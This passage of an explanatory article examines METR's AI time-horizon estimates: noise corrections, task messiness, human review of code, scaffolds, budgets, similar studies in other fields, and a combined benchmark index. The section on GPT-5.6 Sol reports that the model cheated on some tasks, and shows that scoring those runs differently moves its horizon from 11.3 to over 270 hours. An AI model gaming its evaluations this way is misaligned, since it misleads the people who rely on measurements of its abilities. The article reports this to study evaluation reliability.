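| Logistic with one slope for all AI models | 7 h 51 min (−6%) | 5 h 36 min (−3%) |
| Weibull | 6 h 49 min (−39%) | 5 h 13 min (−30%) |

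The percentages compare each result with the same curve before the correction. The four curves gave horizons ranging from about 8 hours 20 minutes to 12 hours before the correction, and their horizons are within about an hour of each other after it, so noisy task lengths probably caused much of the earlier disagreement over the shape of the curve. Noise makes success appear to decline more gradually as tasks get longer. A curve with its own slope flattens to match, which moves its 50% point out among the longest tasks. A curve with the shared slope cannot flatten for one AI model alone, and the correction barely changed its horizon.

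Correcting for noise and leaving out the public tasks together lower the standard estimate from 12 hours to 5 hours 20 minutes. That is still just inside METR's interval of 5 to 66 hours.

The correction is very uncertain because it extends a trend from noisier data to data with less noise than anyone has. When Barry added about as much noise as he thought the data already contained, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 rose by between 0 and 150% in 95% of the simulations. He estimated that the correction would probably reduce this model's horizon by 25 to 40% under METR's standard curve, but for leading AI models in general he could not rule out any reduction from 0 to 60%. SIMEX also assumes that the errors have no overall direction. It does not correct the estimates if researchers tend to overestimate how long the longer tasks take, or if baseliners' times are too short because METR drops the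 failures.

### The effect on the doubling time

Noise in the human times had little effect on the 50% horizons of AI models before Claude Opus 4.5. Correcting for it therefore lowers the end of the trend line but barely changes the rest, which makes growth look slower.

From GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew from about 5 minutes to 12 hours in just under 21 months, doubling every 88 days. Cutting Opus 4.6's horizon by 36% removes 0.65 of a doubling and lengthens the doubling time to 97 days. Barry's full range of cuts, from 0 to 60%, gives doubling times of 88 to 108 days. Over the roughly 14 doublings since GPT-2, the same 36% cut lengthens the doubling time by only 5%. Noise in the human times could therefore explain only a small part of the apparent acceleration since 2024.

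Correcting for the bias from dropping failures would change the horizon in the opposite direction. That bias directly affects only tasks that people completed under timed conditions, which include few of the longest tasks. If researchers estimated the lengths of other tasks by comparing them with timed ones, those estimates inherit some of the bias, but random error is probably a larger problem for them. Applying both corrections to Claude Opus 4.6, with ErnestScribbler's 28 to 47% increase and Barry's 25 to 40% reduction, gives a horizon 0.77 to 1.10 times the published one. Earlier AI models would get only the increase. The newest horizon might then be about right while the older ones are too short, so measured growth would still be somewhat too fast.

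### Lengths in the TH2 suite

Kinniment and colleagues cover difficulty estimation and baselining for TH2 in one appendix to their November 2026 report. The kinds of evidence METR used for its 2025 estimates are harder to obtain for the longer tasks in TH2, because a trial run takes much longer and METR has few timed tasks of similar length to compare them with.

At a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons double 6.7 times in two years. If the longest tasks took people half as long as METR estimates, and this made only the latest horizons twice as long as they should be, the true doubling time would be 4.2 months. If those tasks took twice as long as METR estimates, it would be 3.1 months.

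## What counts as success: automatic scoring, untidy tasks and cheating

METR's fit uses human times and a record of whether the AI model succeeded at each task. Whether an attempt counts as a success depends on what METR asks for and who or what checks the result. A program can confirm that code passes its tests, but not that a colleague would accept it. The tasks a program can grade are also tidier than most work.

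### Messiness ratings

Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how much tidiness matters. They listed 16 features that make real work harder than test tasks and that they expected to cause AI models difficulty. These include an environment that changes on its own, a scarce resource, an opponent who exploits weak play, an irreversible mistake, and no way to check an answer before submitting it. Two contractors and a researcher marked which features each HCAST and RE-Bench task had. A task's messiness score is the number of features it has.

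The average score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. The paper estimates that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

AI models did worse on messier tasks than the tasks' length predicted. Each additional point of messiness lowered the average success rate by about 8 percentage points. Doubling a task's length lowers it by 7 or 8 percentage points, so one point of messiness has about the same effect as doubling the length, and three points have about the same effect as making the task eight times longer.

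The transcripts suggest two reasons. In two of the hardest tasks for their length, the AI models had to guess a hidden function when every probe was costly, and they often could not tell whether their answer was right. They also rarely looked for information before they needed it. In one task, they guessed how to use a programming interface and opened the manual only after an error.

Messiness is a rough measure, though. It explains about a quarter of the variation in success that task length does not. Kwa and colleagues also chose the features partly because current AI models struggled with them, which probably exaggerates the effect of messiness and makes the measure a poor guide to much older or newer models.

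In one small experiment, though, o1 did better on a messier version of a task, which was to find a fact in a folder of documents. In the messier version, the files had meaningless names and the question no longer named the report that held the answer. Human baseliners took 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the report under the name in the question, found nothing because the actual name was slightly different, and guessed. Without a name to search for, it looked more widely. The two versions had only about a hundred runs in total, so some of the rise could be chance, but the change clearly did not hurt o1 as much as it hurt people.

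### Similar progress on tidy and messy tasks

To see whether messiness also affects the trend, Kwa and colleagues split the tasks into a tidier and a messier half. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points in both halves between January 2023 and May 2025. The messier half showed no sign of a plateau.

If each extra point of messiness always halves the time horizon, messier tasks have shorter horizons but the same doubling time. A job with a messiness score of 10 would have a horizon about seven doublings below that of an average METR task. AI models would therefore reach any given horizon on such jobs about four years later if the doubling time is 207 days, or about two years later if it is 110 days.

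But the comparison cannot show that the penalty stays constant, because even the tasks in the messier half are tidy. There is no data above a score of 8 to check the estimate against, and extending it in a straight line soon gives impossible results. Raising the messiness score from 3.2 to 15 would lower the success rate by about 96 percentage points, but most AI models have success rates below 96% to begin with.

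Both halves lacked some features of real work. A program could score every task, and no task required working with or against another autonomous agent. Comparing the halves therefore does not show how fast AI models are improving at work that a program cannot grade or that depends on coordination.

Equal gains in percentage points can also reflect unequal progress. Suppose success on the messier half rose from 10% to 50%, which multiplies the odds of success by nine. The same 40-point gain on the tidier half would multiply the odds by six if it started at 40%, but by more than 15 if it started at 55%. Each doubling of the horizon multiplies the odds by about 1.8, so a larger increase in the odds corresponds to more doublings. The messier half could therefore be improving faster or slower than the tidier one, depending on where each started.

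Training is a reason to expect horizons to grow faster on tasks a program can grade than on other work. In a note on METR's site, one of the paper's main authors points out that AI companies can turn any such task into a training exercise. To avoid overestimating real-world performance, he says, METR would have to build more realistic exercises than the companies do, which is hard. If horizons doubled every 110 days on gradable tasks and every 207 days on other work, the ratio between them would grow about ninefold in two years.

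### The objections of Witkin and Marcus

Witkin argues that METR's main result should have been the one for the messier half of its tasks, because those tasks are closest to real work. No AI model in the version he examined succeeded on more than 30% of them.

Messier tasks also tend to be longer, so the 30% reflects length as well as messiness, which makes it less useful as a warning about the level. On messier tasks shorter than an hour, the success rate rose by 40 points, so it had reached at least 40% by May 2025.

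His other complaint is that AI models may have been trained on the answers. About a third of the full HCAST collection, 64 tasks, has public solutions. Witkin could identify 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in METR's 2025 suite. Of these, 11 consist of tasks with public solutions and another 10 consist of public tasks whose solutions are not public. When Barry removed METR's public tasks from TH1.1, most horizons moved by no more than 10%, so memorisation is less likely to have had a large effect. However, he removed only 28 HCAST tasks, so his private set probably still contained some with public solutions. Memorisation would distort the trend only if newer AI models had memorised more than older ones.

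In their 2025 essay *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus and Ernest Davis praise the care that went into the tasks but call the vertical axis of METR's chart arbitrary. The chart put GPT-4 at four minutes. They think someone could assemble one reasonable set of word-counting and question-answering tasks on which GPT-4 reaches 50% success at 30 seconds, and another on which it reaches 50% at 20 minutes. They also object that the tasks cover only software, and that METR's social media posts left out the paper's qualifications.

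Their two sets would differ by a factor of 40, or more than five doublings. METR's own change of suite moved the first GPT-4's horizon by only 35%, but the same group drew both suites from similar material, so this is a mild test of how much the choice of tasks matters. The example shows how uncertain the level of the horizons is. It is weaker evidence against the trend, which does not change if new tasks move all the horizons by a similar factor.

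Marcus and Davis also consider messiness too simple an explanation of what AI models find hard. Counting words is a tidy task, yet early GPT models failed at it on passages of a dozen words. The 2025 paper partly supports their view. After accounting for how long tasks take humans, it found that tasks that were unexpectedly hard for one model tended to be hard for others too (an average correlation of 0.38), so the tasks share some source of difficulty that human time doesn't capture.

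METR concedes much of this. The 2025 paper lists systematic differences between its tasks and real ones: its tasks are scored automatically, involve no other agents, set loose limits on resources, include few mistakes with serious consequences, and take place in unchanging surroundings. The note on METR's site adds that no task requires going back and forth with a person. This leaves undefined whether an AI model with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project alone or only with regular feedback from a manager. Lee adds that in ordinary jobs, people may disagree about whether someone has done the work well. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks automatic scoring itself steers benchmarks toward clearly defined tasks.

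### Partial credit

The passing score matters even when a program does all the grading. When Kwa and colleagues gave AI models partial credit on tasks with a continuous score, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon rose to nearly two hours, about twice its usual value.

The pass mark was kept because an average score of 0.5 is easier to reach than human-level work half the time. Partial credit probably also makes growth look too fast, since longer tasks are more likely to have continuous scores. If partial credit doubled Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon and left GPT-2's unchanged, the doubling time between the two models would fall by about 8%.

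### Code that passes the tests and code that maintainers accept

A more demanding standard is whether the people responsible for a project would use the code. In August 2025, METR published a comparison of automatic tests with human review. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from open-source software projects. It passed the automatic tests 38% of the time, but none of its solutions was good enough to add to the project without further changes.

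Eighteen tasks is a small sample. If about seven solutions passed the tests and reviewers accepted none, the true acceptance rate for passing solutions could still be as high as a third.

*AI time horizons double every seven months* (2026), a short summary of METR's research, describes METR's 2026 follow-up, in which maintainers reviewed code that had passed SWE-bench's tests. They rejected half of it because its quality was poor or it didn't follow the project's conventions.

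Halving the success rate can have a drastic effect on a horizon. Let q be the share of passing solutions that a maintainer would accept and p(t) the chance of passing the tests on a task of length t. The chance of producing acceptable code is then

q·p(t)

If q is one half at every task length, this chance stays below 50% even on the easiest tasks, so the AI model has no 50% horizon under human review. Its 25% horizon under human review would equal its 50% horizon under automatic tests. The true effect is probably less extreme, because maintainers presumably reject fewer of the very simple changes.

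The trend depends on how q changes. If q and the slope of the curves are the same for every AI model, human review shortens all the horizons by the same factor and leaves the doubling time unchanged. If newer AI models write cleaner code, q rises and horizons under review grow faster than METR's. With the shared slope of about 0.84 that Barry's figures imply, raising q from 70% to 90% would more than double the 50% horizon under review without any improvement on the tests. If q fell, perhaps because companies train their AI models to satisfy tests, horizons under review would grow more slowly than METR's.

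Human review is slow and has errors of its own. When METR asked people to score solutions to issues from its own code repository, different maintainers' scores had correlations of 88 to 91%, but correlations involving contractors were only 50 to 60%. Kwa and colleagues found that maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes per solution and contractors took eight. At that pace, a maintainer would need almost 60 hours to review the roughly 1,000 runs in a full evaluation, and far longer if the solutions came from day-long tasks. METR would also need maintainers who know each project.

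### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In 2025, METR reported that cheating did not meaningfully affect its results. By June 2026, its estimate of the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, depended on how it treated cheating. METR's post on this model gives three values, which differ in how they treat runs in which the model cheated. The last column of the table is an invented example.

| Rule for runs with cheating | GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon | Success rate in the example |
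|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 40% |
| Discard them | about 71 hours | 67% |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | 80% |

In the example, an AI model makes ten attempts at some long tasks. It succeeds honestly in four, fails honestly in two and cheats in four. Its success rate is 40% if the cheating attempts count as failures, 67% if they are excluded and 80% if they count as successes.

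These success rates correspond to odds of 2/3, 2 and 4. If the odds changed by the same factors at every task length, and the slope of the curve stayed at 0.6 (the value for Claude Opus 4.6), the horizon would be about 6 times as long under the second rule as under the first, and about 20 times as long under the third. METR's values for GPT-5.6 Sol differ by factors of about 6 and at least 24. When the curve is shallow, a moderate amount of cheating can therefore produce large differences in the estimated horizon.

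Each rule implies a guess about how the AI model would have done without cheating. Counting cheating runs as failures assumes that it would never have succeeded, and counting them as successes assumes that it always would have. Discarding them assumes that it would have succeeded as often as it did in the runs where it didn't cheat, which is too generous if it cheats mainly when it is stuck.

Scoring runs with cheating as failures makes sense when measuring how much usable work an AI model delivers, because cheating leaves the task undone. But this scoring may understate what the model could do if it attempted the task without cheating.

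METR does not consider any of the three values robust. Two are far above 16 hours, the point beyond which METR calls TH1.1 unreliable, and 270 hours is nine times the length of the longest tasks in the suite. The update log on METR's chart page still had no entry for GPT-5.6 Sol in September.

The rule for scoring cheating also changes the estimated trend. Measured from GPT-4o to GPT-5.6 Sol, the doubling time is roughly 110 days if cheating counts as failure, 80 days if METR discards those runs and 65 days or less if they count as successes. The whole difference comes from how METR scores one model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Applying the same rule to every model would make the comparison consistent, but the choice of rule would still affect the trend if newer models cheat more often than older ones.

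### The software around an AI model and its budget

METR's results describe an AI model together with its scaffold. For most models in the 2025 paper, METR used a simple scaffold in which the model chose one command at a time. METR built a more elaborate scaffold for o1, which had trouble using tools. At each step, o1 proposed six actions and rated each one twice, and the scaffold carried out the action with the highest average rating.

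METR's engineers spent two to three weeks each on getting good results from o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but made at most minor changes for the other models. Kwa and colleagues therefore treat their results as a reasonable lower bound on what the models could do. Extra effort on the newest models would make progress look faster than it was.

In his 2026 essay, Marcus argues that much of the recent progress probably comes from such surrounding software, including code interpreters and programs that check answers, rather than from larger AI models. If so, the gains would be just as real for users, but forecasts would be affected, since tools and AI models may stop improving at different times. Surrounding software explains little of the growth in the 2025 paper, where most AI models used the same scaffold.

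Better commercial software also seems to have made little difference to METR's later results. According to a comment on the forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, METR compared Codex and Claude Code, the coding programs of OpenAI and Anthropic, with its own scaffolds and found no significant difference. The comment gives no figures, and with so few long tasks, METR could easily have missed a modest improvement.

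A larger computing budget lets an AI model reason for longer, test more ideas or start again. In the 2025 paper, every AI model did better with a larger budget, but most stopped improving well before METR's limit. More than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would have cost, so there was room to spend more on methods such as making several attempts and keeping the best one.

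GPT-5 solved about a third of the tasks near its horizon on some attempts but not others, and it always solved another third. With enough attempts and a reliable way to recognise a correct answer, it could have solved both groups, or about two thirds of the tasks instead of half. If the odds of success improved by the same factor at other task lengths, a curve with a slope of 1 would double its horizon. Extra attempts help less on messy tasks, which often lack a reliable way to check answers.

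METR has also tried a measure that makes the budget explicit, called the expenditure horizon. This is the amount of spending at which an AI model and a person achieve the same improvement. The AI model is cheaper below that amount and the person is cheaper above it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first test, which used a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR let six AI models spend up to $10,000 per run trying to improve on an already highly optimised entry.

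The models' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 shortened the training time by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. METR estimated that a 1% gain would cost people roughly $2,500 to achieve, based on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates of the work involved. It stresses that this figure is very uncertain.

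The expenditure horizon counts improvements of any size, so it doesn't require a passing score. However, it depends on other choices, such as the hourly wage and the price of computing. If human work cost twice as much, the AI models would remain the cheaper option up to a larger budget, even though they were no more capable.

### Tasks that require judgement

In their November 2026 report, Kinniment and colleagues tested AI models on longer tasks and also on their judgement in work relevant to AI research. In one task, the models designed new evaluations of AI models. METR's researchers scored these evaluations and considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports, citing MIT Technology Review. In another task, AI models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed the more creative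 tests and was not surprised by the results.

Neither result converts easily into a time horizon, because fitting METR's curve requires a mix of successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. When every attempt fails, the data can show at most that the horizon is shorter than the tasks. The maximum-likelihood fit keeps improving as the estimated horizon shrinks, so no value fits best.

The philosophical arguments pose a different difficulty. Scoring them well requires good judgement, and an argument that takes longer to read is not necessarily harder to assess. An AI model can be somewhat worse than people at scoring them without starting to fail at any particular task length. The time people take would place the result on METR's scale only if it predicted whether models succeed, as it does for software tasks.

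The standard of success also depends on the judges. METR's staff decided which evaluations were useful, and an organisation with different research interests might have accepted some that they rejected. Using several independent judges would show how much of the result depends on METR's preferences, but it would not measure how long the work takes a human.

Uniform failures do not show that progress is slow. The AI models METR tested from before 2023 scored zero on the messier half of its software tasks, but later models improved quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that success in real research work at the company ranges from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some of the software that serves AI models to users. Estimating a trend in judgement would require giving later AI models the same assignments and scoring them by the same standard.

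## The same method applied to other kinds of tasks

Researchers have estimated time horizons for fields including hacking, mathematics and office work. If METR's doubling time were the result of something unusual about its own tasks, other sets of tasks should give very different doubling times.

### METR's comparison across fields

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated time horizons from nine existing benchmarks, mostly using already public scores. METR did not write the tasks or run most of the tests, except for those in its own suite.

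Many public leaderboards give only one overall score per AI model, which isn't enough to estimate both a horizon and a slope. For these, METR assumed the average slope from its own suite, where doubling a task's length divides the odds of success by about 1.8, and then found the horizon that would produce the published score. On METR's own tasks, this shortcut gave horizons within a factor of two of those from the usual method, and mostly within 25%.

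On science questions, mathematics contests, competitive programming and METR's software tasks, models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, which doubled every two to six months. Their horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew about as fast. METR put this field about two years behind the others, which is consistent with a 50-fold gap, since 5.6 doublings at four months each take 22 months. Clumsy tools may explain part of the gap. The OSWorld paper, which introduced one of the two computer-use benchmarks, reports inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of the failures examined.

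Tesla's driver-assistance software improved much more slowly, with its time horizon doubling about every 20 months. METR treated an hour of driving without a disengagement as success on an hour-long task and took its data from a website that combines surveys and tracking apps. Drivers may use the software only where they trust it, and METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla, so the figure is a better measure of Tesla's software than of self-driving in general. METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

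The human times are the weakest part of the comparison. For programming problems, Thomas Kwa, first author of METR's original paper, used the approximate times he had taken on practice problems while preparing for job interviews: 8 minutes for easy ones, 20 for medium and 40 for hard. For one mathematics benchmark, he timed himself on 28 questions and got 24 right. For another, he divided an exam's three hours among its 15 questions, assuming the longest took five times as long as the shortest.

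If Kwa is uniformly faster or slower than other people, only the level of the estimates changes. The assumed range of task lengths matters more. If hard programming problems take ten times as long as easy ones rather than five, the same scores imply a doubling time about 30% shorter.

### Where human time hardly predicts success

METR excluded a benchmark from its main comparison if task length was only weakly related to success, meaning that for more than half of the AI models, doubling a task's length reduced the odds of success by a factor of less than 1.28.

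Questions about videos failed this test. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolated from those results, its success rate would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. On another benchmark, METR counted only the length of the segments containing the answer and again found little or no relationship between length and success. Video length is also a poor substitute for the time a person would need, because a person can skip through a recording. Prices paid for freelance coding jobs were no better at predicting which jobs o1 could do.

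A flat curve causes trouble for the doubling time as well as the horizon. Suppose the logarithm of the odds of success is

a + δT − β ln t

where T is the AI model's release date and t the length of the task. Each day of progress adds δ. To keep the success rate fixed, ln t has to rise by δ/β per day, so

doubling time = β ln 2 / δ

The doubling time is proportional to the slope β. When success barely depends on task length, a small improvement greatly increases the length at which the success rate is 50%, so the doubling time looks very short.

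### Tasks from ordinary jobs

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) came close to this extreme. It started from the US Department of Labor's database of occupational tasks and kept those where GPT-4 estimated that an AI model could save at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 turned these tasks into self-contained scenarios of about 150 words, and 41 AI models wrote answers of up to 700 words.

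People with at least six months' experience in the occupation then rated the answers, without being told that AI had written them. They also reported how long the task would take. An answer counted as a success if the rater thought a manager would find it at least minimally sufficient without edits. The data cover 6,648 tasks and about 60,000 ratings, with a median task length of 2.75 hours.

The average success rate was 60%, and length made little difference. A task ten times as long had about 24% lower odds of success. For leading AI models in mid-2024, the fit predicts success rates of 67% on six-minute tasks and 44% on five-day tasks. When Mertens and colleagues re-fitted METR's data, a tenfold increase in length lowered the odds by 66%. The shared slope implied by Barry's figures gives a drop of about 85%, so the contrast may be even larger than Mertens and colleagues report.

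The study's title refers to this difference in shape. With a steep curve, AI models go quickly from failing at a kind of task to succeeding at it, like a wave hitting. With a flat curve, success rises gradually on both short and long tasks.

Mertens and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 2.7 months on workplace tasks, slightly shorter than METR's 89 days. But success on those tasks depends so weakly on their length that this doubling time means the odds of success grew by only 40 to 50% a year. On METR's tasks, a doubling time of 89 days means the odds grew about 11-fold a year. If success on the workplace tasks depended on length as strongly as it does in METR's suite, the same yearly improvement in the odds would give a doubling time of about a year and a half.

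Mertens and colleagues warn about this problem and prefer to measure progress by success rates. They found that failure rates halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years. When they counted only answers of superior quality, the doubling time fell to 1.6 months, but failure rates took longer to halve, at 3.2 to 4.5 years. The estimated doubling time also changed as the sample grew. It was 3.8 months in a preliminary version from March 2026, which had 17,000 ratings.

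A lack of very short tasks is not the main reason the curve is so flat, because METR's curve stays steep without them. Errors in the reported task lengths would flatten the curve, but Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference. Smaller errors could still distort the doubling time, because they reduce β without reducing δ. If the true slope were a third steeper, the doubling time would be 3.6 months. Inconsistent ratings would reduce both β and δ, so they would affect the ratio less.

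Mertens and colleagues think the kind of work may matter more, because many workplace tasks have no single correct answer. But the slope for computer and mathematical occupations was about the same as the slope for all occupations together, so the way they set the tasks is also a plausible cause. When five days of work is condensed into a short scenario and a 700-word answer, it no longer involves searching through files, using software or going back and forth with coworkers.

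In half of the 22 job families, the slope relating success to task length was statistically indistinguishable from zero, so a time horizon means little for those families. Across all the tasks, doubling the length divided the odds of success by only about 1.08, well below the 1.28 that METR required in its own comparison.

### Hacking tasks

*AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) applied METR's method to 552 tasks, ranging from single terminal commands to contest problems in which players break into a system to find a hidden string of text. Peters, a software engineer, called the study a rough research note. He estimated how long most of the tasks take people, largely with help from an AI model. For 40 contest problems, he relied mainly on the time the first team took to solve each one.

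Peters found a 50% horizon of six minutes, which had doubled about every five months since 2019. METR's horizon for software was about ten times longer at the time. Peters suggests that much of this difference could be due to the speed of elite contest teams, since tasks look shorter when they are timed on faster people.

The five-month figure depends on a long extrapolation. At that pace, a horizon of six minutes in June 2025 implies that GPT-2's horizon was a few hundredths of a second, but the shortest task takes half a second. If GPT-2's horizon had been half a second, the average doubling time would have been seven months.

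Peters then looked for better human completion times, and in *Extending Cyber Task Horizons* (2025) he asked for leads to a security professional who could help with the estimates. In *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*, Peters says that funding for his move into AI safety led to the founding of Lyptus Research. The Lyptus study used 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. It found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

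The long-run doubling time is almost twice that of Peters's first study, although both studies applied METR's method to hacking tasks and measured progress from 2019. Changing the tasks, the human times and some of the AI models therefore changed the estimate about as much as moving the starting year from 2019 to 2024 does on METR's suite.

The computing budget also greatly affects the measured horizon. Leading AI models had a horizon of 3.1 hours when limited to two million tokens, the word fragments that they read and write. A larger budget raised it to 10.5 hours, a gain equivalent to ten months of progress at the pace since 2024.

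The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has its own collection of hacking tasks. It timed experts on more than a third of them and relied on expert estimates for the rest. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports horizons at 80% reliability, such as 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months, at both 50% and 80% reliability. By February 2026, its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months, which raises the implied annual growth from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

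The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever AI model is left out, and AISI concludes that the trend does not depend on individual models. But AISI's estimate from three months earlier lies far outside that range. Removing one model at a time shows how sensitive the trend line is to its existing points, and gives little idea of how far the next few releases could move it.

AISI's tasks are also close to saturation. The longest takes 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. Both models had a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, which AISI keeps partly so that models fail often enough for it to calculate a horizon.

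Limiting the budget makes results comparable over time, but it probably makes growth look slower, because AISI finds that recent models benefit most from larger budgets. If a bigger budget lengthened the newest model's horizon as much as in the Lyptus study and left the oldest model's unchanged, a doubling time of 5.7 months measured over two years would fall to about 4 months.

### Mathematics puzzles

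*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (Holmes and Schmitt, 2026) used 50 problems from a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by programming. The human time for each problem came from its five fastest published solutions, counted from when the site posted the problem. The best model's 50% horizon rose from about 5 minutes in March 2025 to 4.3 hours for GPT-5.4 a year later. A line fitted to the horizons of seven models gives a doubling time of about 75 days.

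The choice of human times again makes a large difference. GPT-5.4's horizon is 2.7 hours when based on the single fastest solver and 107 hours when based on the fastest 50, some of whom probably started hours or days late. This change makes GPT-5.4's horizon 40 times longer but Claude Opus 4.6's only 14 times longer, so it alters the gaps between models and could also alter the trend.

### How much the agreement is worth

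| Study | Tasks | Source of human times | Success threshold | AI models in the trend | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, across fields | Nine benchmarks | Mostly estimates, annotations and recordings | 50% | Record-setting ones up to 2025 | 2–6 months in science, mathematics and coding; about 20 for Tesla |
| Peters | 552 hacking and terminal tasks | Mostly AI-assisted estimates | 50% | Seven, from 2019 to June 2025 | About 5 months |
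| Lyptus Research, as reported by The Decoder | 291 hacking tasks | Study with ten security experts | 50% | Releases from 2019 to 2026 | 9.8 months; 5.7 since 2024 |
| AISI | Hacking tasks of up to 12 hours | Over a third timed, the rest estimated by experts | 80% | Leading ones from late 2024 to February 2026 | 4.7 months (earlier estimate: 8) |
| Mertens and colleagues | 6,648 workplace tasks | Workers' own reports | Any fixed rate, since the fit uses one slope | Leading ones from mid-2024 to August 2025 | 2.7 months |
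| Holmes and Schmitt | 50 mathematics puzzles | Five fastest published solutions | 50% | Seven, from March 2025 to March 2026 | About 2.5 months |

Apart from Tesla's, all of these doubling times are between two and ten months. This is good evidence that the rapid exponential growth METR found is not just a result of which tasks it chose. The best comparison comes from AISI, which got a doubling time of 4.7 months on its own tasks and 4.2 months when it fitted a trend to METR's 80% horizons from late 2024 onward. Different people wrote and timed the two sets of tasks, but the threshold and the period were nearly the same.

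The agreement is loose, though. In two years, a horizon that doubles every six months grows 16-fold, while one that doubles every two months grows about 4,000-fold. Mertens and colleagues' figure adds little support, because the flat curve is the main reason it is so short.

The studies also share many of METR's possible errors. They fit the same kind of curve, most draw a line through a handful of record-setting AI models, and few have many timed attempts at their longest tasks. If people generally overestimate how long hard tasks take, for example, several of these studies would overstate the growth rate, and comparing them would not reveal the error.

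Testing the same AI models is not an error in itself, since a real improvement should show up in every study. But nearly all of the studies use tasks whose answers are easy to check. METR points out that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes it easy to train AI models to do better on them, and that researchers may build benchmarks in fields where they expect progress soon. A surge in training on checkable tasks could therefore speed up all these trends without a similar gain in other work.

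METR's comparison also covers hardly any of the skills needed for management and nursing, which METR calls the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. Computer use was the main field with short horizons, so METR could not say whether other weak fields would catch up or stagnate. This makes it harder to predict when AI could take over a whole job, because the date probably depends on the last skills that AI models master.

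## Indices that combine many benchmarks

Studies of hacking, mathematics and office work each produce their own trend. The ECI instead gives each AI model a single score based on many benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method.

Each benchmark can distinguish AI models only within a limited range of ability. GPT-2 and its predecessor would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. o1 and o3 would probably both score close to 100% on WinoGrande, an easy common-sense test from 2019. An index has to connect such tests through AI models that have been tested on more than one of them.

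### From scores to abilities

For each AI model and benchmark, Ho and colleagues assume that

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the AI model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. σ is the same logistic function that METR uses. An AI model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A model one unit above the difficulty scores 73% if the slope is 1 and 95% if the slope is 3, so a steep benchmark goes from too hard to too easy within a narrow range of ability.

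A program fits all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together by minimising the squared error between predicted and real scores, plus a mild regularisation penalty. The fit does not use release dates, so it does not assume a trend over time.

Item-response theory normally uses the answer to every question, but Ho and colleagues use the average score on each benchmark because answers to individual questions are often unavailable. This lets them include more benchmarks, but it means splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without adding any data.

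Ho and colleagues' data cover 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks but contain only 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores, less than a fifth. The fit ignores missing scores instead of counting them as zeros. They also exclude AI models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because such models do little to connect the benchmarks with each other.

In an invented example of how the connection works, benchmark A has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, and nobody has tested AI model Z on it.

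| AI model | Score on A | Score on B | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | 12% | 0 |
| Y | 73% | 50% | 1 |
| Z | missing | 88% | 2 |

The scores on A put X's ability at 0 and Y's at 1. Y scores 50% on B, so B's difficulty is also 1. X's ability is one unit below that, and it scores 12% on B, so B's slope must be 2, because σ(−2) is 0.12. Z scores 88% on B, so 2(C − 1) equals 2, and Z's ability, C, is 2. The fit predicts that Z would score σ(2), or 88%, on A.

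Z's result on B can be linked to A only because X and Y were tested on both. If B measures a skill that Z's developer trained heavily, Z's estimated ability will be too high, because there is no other result to correct it.

### How the scale gets its numbers

The scores do not fully determine the abilities, difficulties and slopes. Adding 5 to every ability and difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope. Ho and colleagues settle this by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, as the example does for A. If B had these values instead, the abilities of X, Y and Z would be −2, 0 and 2.

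The public version of the ECI uses different units again. Gregory Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that GPT-5 scored 2.7 on the original scale and 150 on the current one. Neither number means much by itself. As Nguyen and Fithian note, METR measures ability by how long tasks take humans, while Epoch AI gives up an outside reference of this kind to combine many benchmarks.

Changing the zero point or unit does not affect comparisons between rates of progress. In the example, the step from Y to Z equals the step from X to Y under either choice.

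### Choosing benchmarks and results

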